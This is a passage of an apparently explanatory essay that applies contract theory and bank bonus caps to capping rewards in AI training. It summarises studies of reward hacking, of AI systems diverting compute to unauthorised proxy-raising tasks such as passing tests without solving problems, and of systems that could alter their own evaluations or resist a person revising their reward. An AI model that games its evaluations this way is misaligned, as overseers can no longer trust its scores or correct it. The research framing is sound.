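Applying restructuring to AI requires a second analogy, in which a regulator sets the limit, the developer corresponds to the bank, and commercial pressure corresponds to competition for staff. Suppose a regulator worries that chatbots flatter their users, and limits how far training on user ratings may move a model, measured by KL divergence. A developer competing for customers still wants high ratings. It can obey the limit in training, then use best-of-n sampling, generating 16 answers and showing users only the one with the highest predicted rating. This moves the answers users see up to about 1.8 further from the trained model by the same measure. As with HSBC's allowance, the developer would obey the rule while restoring much of what the rule was meant to limit. A limit on the answers users see, however the developer produced them, would prevent this.

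The second mapping also covers companies that sell work done by AI, since they earn real money and can turn a contract down. In Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, a client pays a provider to complete a task but cannot see which language model the provider uses or how much text the model generates while working. Charging by the token rewards long-winded work, or secretly using a cheaper model. Sreenivas and Larson study a contract that gives the provider a share of the value of the result instead. Accuracy rises with the amount of text but levels off:

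accuracy = M · (1 − e^(−kx))

M is the highest accuracy the model can reach, x is the number of tokens, and k sets how quickly accuracy levels off. The provider chooses the model and number of tokens that maximize its profit.

Suppose the better model can reach 90% accuracy and is worth running once the provider's share exceeds 9%, while the cheaper model can reach 60% and is worth running above 4%. The provider switches from the cheaper model to the better one at a share of just under 42%.

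| Provider's share | Model used | Accuracy | Client's share of the value, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42% | Better | 71% | 41 |
| 40% | Cheaper | 54% | 32 |
| 20% | Cheaper | 48% | 38 |

A cap only slightly below the share the client would otherwise offer can have a large effect. Without a cap, the client does best by offering the provider about 42%. Under a 40% cap, no permitted offer will get the better model, so the client drops the offer to 20% and accuracy falls from 71% to 48%.

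Sreenivas and Larson fitted the model to pairs of open-weight language models on mathematics and general knowledge questions. Simple learning algorithms in the roles of client and provider ended up with contracts close to those the model predicted. This supports the model's mathematics, but real providers have reputations to protect, and real clients often struggle to measure quality.

### Objectives that leave something out

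Contract theory also helps explain what happens in training when the reward omits things people value. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) use the example of a video platform whose overall value is the sum of four quantities: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Because attention is limited, the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The platform's system is rewarded only for advertising revenue and engagement quality.

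| Stage | Revenue and engagement quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 |

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this kind of decline can be arbitrarily bad for any fixed proxy that omits some quality and always rewards more of what it includes. Their proof requires that extreme trade-offs are impossible or undesirable, and that at least one omitted quality can fall far enough.

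A cap would break the theorem's assumption that more is always better. If the reward stopped rising once revenue and engagement quality totalled 10, the system would have no reason to go past the best point. But it could still let diversity and well-being fall to zero and keep its full reward, leaving an overall value of 10.

The paper's remedies address the omission directly. In one, the system must leave everything outside its reward unchanged. In another, a person keeps revising the reward. Combining them leads to the best outcome. In the example, the person first has the system optimize revenue and diversity together while engagement quality and well-being stay fixed, which brings revenue and diversity to 5. The person then does the same with the other pair. The combination works only if the person can intervene often enough and the system doesn't resist.

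*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) finds conditions under which a proxy can lead to catastrophe even though it includes everything people care about. The result covers which proxies can exist and can't be used to estimate how often training will produce one.

### Qualities that nobody scores

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, by Wang and Huang, applies the multitask model more directly. It assumes that good work has several qualities, that the evaluation covers only some of them, that the system responds to the evaluation, and that its effort (computing time, for example) is finite. The system behaves as if it gave each quality a weight:

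scored quality: λ·r + (1 − λ)·w

unscored quality: (1 − λ)·w

Here w is the weight the designer gives the quality, r is its weight in the evaluation, and λ is how much the evaluation, rather than the designer's real goal, drives behaviour. Wang and Huang prove that an unscored quality never gets more effort than the designer would choose, and usually gets less.

Suppose friendliness, detail and accuracy matter equally to the designer, but the evaluation scores only the first two. All the weights w and r are 1, λ is 0.5, and each quality grows with the square root of the effort put into it.

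| Share of effort | Friendliness | Detail | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer's choice | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Evaluation scores friendliness and detail | 44% | 44% | 11% |
| Evaluation scores detail only | 17% | 67% | 17% |

In the last row, a very low cap removes almost all the reward for friendliness. About four-fifths of the freed effort goes to detail, which still earns a score, and only a fifth goes to accuracy.

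Wang and Huang also propose an index that developers could calculate before releasing a system: the system's weight on a quality divided by the designer's. They interpret a value below 1 as a sign that the quality will get too little effort, but this isn't always true. If the evaluation weights in the example were 0.8, friendliness and detail would each have an index of 0.9 but still get 43% of the effort, more than the designer wants. Whether a quality gets too little effort depends on how its index compares with the others, so the index is better suited to ranking qualities than to judging each one alone.

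Wang and Huang predict that the problem will worsen as systems get more tools, because tools interact. If half of all pairs of tools create something new to check, 10 tools create about 33 qualities to check and 100 tools create about 2,575. A team that checks three qualities per tool would cover 92% of them with 10 tools and 12% with 100. They argue that one overall judgement of the finished work could not cover everything, because it produces only a single number. But the designer's own objective in their model is also a single number. An overall score that weighted every quality correctly would remove the distortion, although finding the right weights is hard.

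The proof is also less relevant when qualities improve together. For example, careful reasoning can make an answer both more coherent and more accurate, so rewarding coherence may also improve accuracy. The proof doesn't apply when the evaluation covers everything that matters, as it might for a program with a complete formal specification.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest two ways to reduce the distortion. A designer can reward the measurable task less, such as speed in a self-driving car, so that weaker signals about cooperating with other drivers still count. Or the designer can reward broader results. For a system that tags photographs for a social network, the reward could also depend on advertising revenue and bad publicity, much as an owner gains or loses from everything a business does.

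### The shape of a bounded reward

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* treats the developer and the language model as players in a Stackelberg game. The developer moves first, choosing a reward in anticipation of the model's response, and the model then maximizes that reward subject to a KL penalty. Even if the developer knows exactly what users value, using that as the reward may not serve them best, because the penalty pulls the model back towards its original behaviour.

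In the paper's example, a model gives politically slanted answers 90% of the time and neutral ones 10% of the time. The user values a slanted answer at 1 and a neutral one at 2. With those values as rewards and a penalty strength of 1, the share of neutral answers rises only to 23%. With rewards of 0 for slanted answers and 3 for neutral ones, it rises to 69%.

If the reward must lie between 0 and a maximum B, the best choice is to give B to every answer whose value is above a threshold and 0 to every answer below it. The threshold should equal the average value of the answers the model ends up giving. The bound limits how far the model can move, and the threshold determines what that movement achieves. This result assumes that the developer can rank answers correctly, so it doesn't solve the problem of a flawed reward model.

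### Market prices as a restraint

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models an economy in which each firm's AI system divides its computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task that raises a proxy score, such as passing a test without solving the underlying problem. The system gives weight to both the firm's profit and the score. When systems across the economy divert more capacity to the unauthorised task, firms need fewer workers and wages fall. Useful computing then becomes more profitable at the margin, which discourages further diversion.

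Diversion also makes an economy-wide loss of income more likely. Such a loss reduces the return on useful work but doesn't change the proxy score, so it encourages more diversion. In one example, the same economy can settle with either 3% or 87% of its capacity diverted.

Pinter's model offers some support for rewards that level off. With capacity held fixed, making the extra reward for a better proxy score shrink faster does not increase diversion and may reduce it. But the model assumes a system that weighs profit against its score, so it describes a reward-seeking system better than a policy that reward has shaped but that does not seek reward.

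### What the economic models assume

Most principal-agent models assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, but a central worry about advanced AI is that a system will find a harmful action its designers never considered. Economists can add such an action to a model, but the harm then follows almost directly from that assumption. The model cannot be used to estimate how likely real designers are to overlook a harmful action.

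Principal-agent models rarely include an agent more capable than its principal, and they usually assume that someone can enforce the contract. A cap is easy to enforce when it is a line of code that the system cannot change, but not when the system can alter its own evaluation. Changing one assumption can also reverse a model's conclusions, as happens in the multitask model when tasks are complements instead of substitutes. These models are therefore more useful for choosing what to test than for predicting how a particular AI system will behave.

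### Cap the total instead of one component

The EU limited bonuses relative to fixed pay, and large British banks responded by raising fixed pay. The Atari experiments support the same lesson for AI, that capping one part of an incentive can shift behaviour towards the parts left uncapped. Clipping the reward for each event led agents to favour frequent small rewards.

Pinter's results are less favourable. In an example with two sectors, a small charge on AI capacity had these effects, measured per unit of the charge:

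| Where the charge applies | Change in diverted capacity | Change in human welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Sector 1 | −0.279 | +0.029 |
| Sector 2 | +0.024 | −0.007 |
| Both | −0.256 | +0.022 |

Charging only the right sector worked best, but charging both was safer than charging only the wrong one. This result is only indirect evidence for the lesson, because it concerns charges on capacity in a simplified model of an economy.

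A cap on the total has its own weakness in training: if friendliness is easier to improve than accuracy, a model can reach the cap through friendliness alone. A developer could test whether the lesson from pay regulation holds by training four copies of a language model on the sum of an accuracy score and a friendliness score: one with no cap, one with a cap on friendliness, one with a cap on each score, and one with a cap on the sum. Human judges would then compare the copies' answers without seeing the scores. If the lesson holds, they should prefer the answers from the copy with a capped sum to those from the copy with only friendliness capped.

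### Exempt categories fill up

US companies used the performance-pay exemption to protect large packages from the $1 million limit, although they shifted less pay into exempt forms than critics of the exemption thought. Wang and Huang describe a similar "whack-a-mole" pattern in AI, in which developers fix one kind of reward hacking and another appears in a quality they weren't monitoring. They offer this as a general observation and don't measure it.

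An exempt category of pay is closer to a quality that earns reward without a cap, like detail in the example above, than to a quality that the evaluation ignores. Employees still receive money through the exempt category, whereas an ignored quality earns the policy no reward, so there is little incentive to increase it.

A developer could test this lesson with a reward model that overvalues long answers, bullet points and flattery. The developer would train two copies of the same saved model against it, capping the credit for length in only one. If the lesson carries over, bullet points and flattery will increase more under the cap. If they increase less, they may be complements to length, since a longer answer has more room for both. Repeating the experiment with a cap on each feature in turn would show whether the developer could have used the reward model's sensitivity to each feature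 to predict which would replace the capped one.

### A ceiling can become a target

Executive salaries bunched near $1 million after the US tax limit, and some companies that had been paying less raised cash pay. In AI training, Moskovitz and colleagues deliberately turned ceilings into targets, and got better results by holding two scores at chosen values than by only stopping them from going higher. Their result doesn't show that an AI system will settle at a ceiling when its developers don't intend it to.

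Theory gives a reason to expect no bunching in the simplest case. The threshold reward in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* makes every answer above the threshold more likely by the same factor, so excellent answers remain as common relative to barely adequate ones as they were before. Bunching becomes likely if training also penalises something that quality requires, such as length. When a short, adequate answer and a long, excellent one receive the same capped reward, even a small length penalty favours the short one.

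To test this, a developer could train models with the reward ceiling at several levels, with and without a penalty for each token, and have independent judges rate the answers. If the ratings cluster near the ceiling and move with it only in the runs with a penalty, the penalty is the cause. Clustering in the runs without a penalty would count against this explanation.

### A cap can remove useful pressure or safeguards

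British banks that moved pay out of bonuses could no longer reduce or recover it through malus and clawback. The contact lens manufacturer's revenue rose after it dropped its pay ceiling and sales quotas at the same time.

The AI evidence is mixed on whether caps remove useful pressure. Fu and colleagues found that bounded rewards often preserved quality that uncapped training destroyed. But the Stackelberg paper added a plain ceiling to two methods for steering a model as it writes, and the answers' average score rose slightly with one, from 3.26 to 3.29, and fell with the other, from 3.10 to 2.96. The threshold design, with a smoothed step, reached 3.40 and 3.37 respectively. The same reward model both steered and scored the answers, so the scores may not reflect faults that people would notice.

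The risk to safeguards depends on whether the developer applies the cap before or after subtracting penalties. Suppose a developer scores helpfulness, subtracts 3 for unsafe content and wants a cap of 5.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Penalty | Ceiling on the final sum | Ceiling on helpfulness, then penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 9 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Unsafe | 9 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

When the ceiling applies to the final sum, the penalty has no effect on the reward, so training no longer favours the safe answer. This complicates the first lesson, because capping the total can disable a safeguard. A developer who wants to limit the total should cap the sum of the positive scores and then subtract penalties.

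Whether this matters in practice depends on how often unsafe answers score far enough above the ceiling. A developer could test this by training one model with each order of calculation and comparing how often the two models give unsafe answers to new prompts. A third model, trained with the penalty but no ceiling, would show whether the ceiling caused the difference.

### Lifting a cap does not restore the earlier state

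After the UK lifted its cap, top managers' pay shifted back towards bonuses, but their total pay also rose relative to pay at EU banks. This is limited evidence for the lesson, because nobody knows what they would have earned if the cap had never existed.

History can matter in AI too. Wolf and colleagues kept training a language model after it had been overoptimized, and it did not recover. But this result concerns the damage from too much optimization, not the removal of a cap.

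In Pinter's model, a temporary increase in the proxy weight could have lasting effects. At a weight of 0.023, both high and low diversion are possible, but above about 0.027, only high diversion is possible. If the weight rose past 0.027 and then returned to 0.023, the economy could remain at high diversion. The weight would have to fall below about 0.017 to rule out high diversion. This is only a possibility, because the model doesn't describe how an economy moves between outcomes.

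Unlike bank regulators, developers can save a copy of a model before imposing a cap and return to it later. The lesson therefore matters mainly when they want to keep what the model learned under the cap. To test it, they could train one copy without a cap throughout and another with a cap for only the first half of training. If the second copy's behaviour comes to match the first's, lifting the cap has restored the uncapped state. If a difference persists, they could extend both runs to check whether the second copy needs more time.
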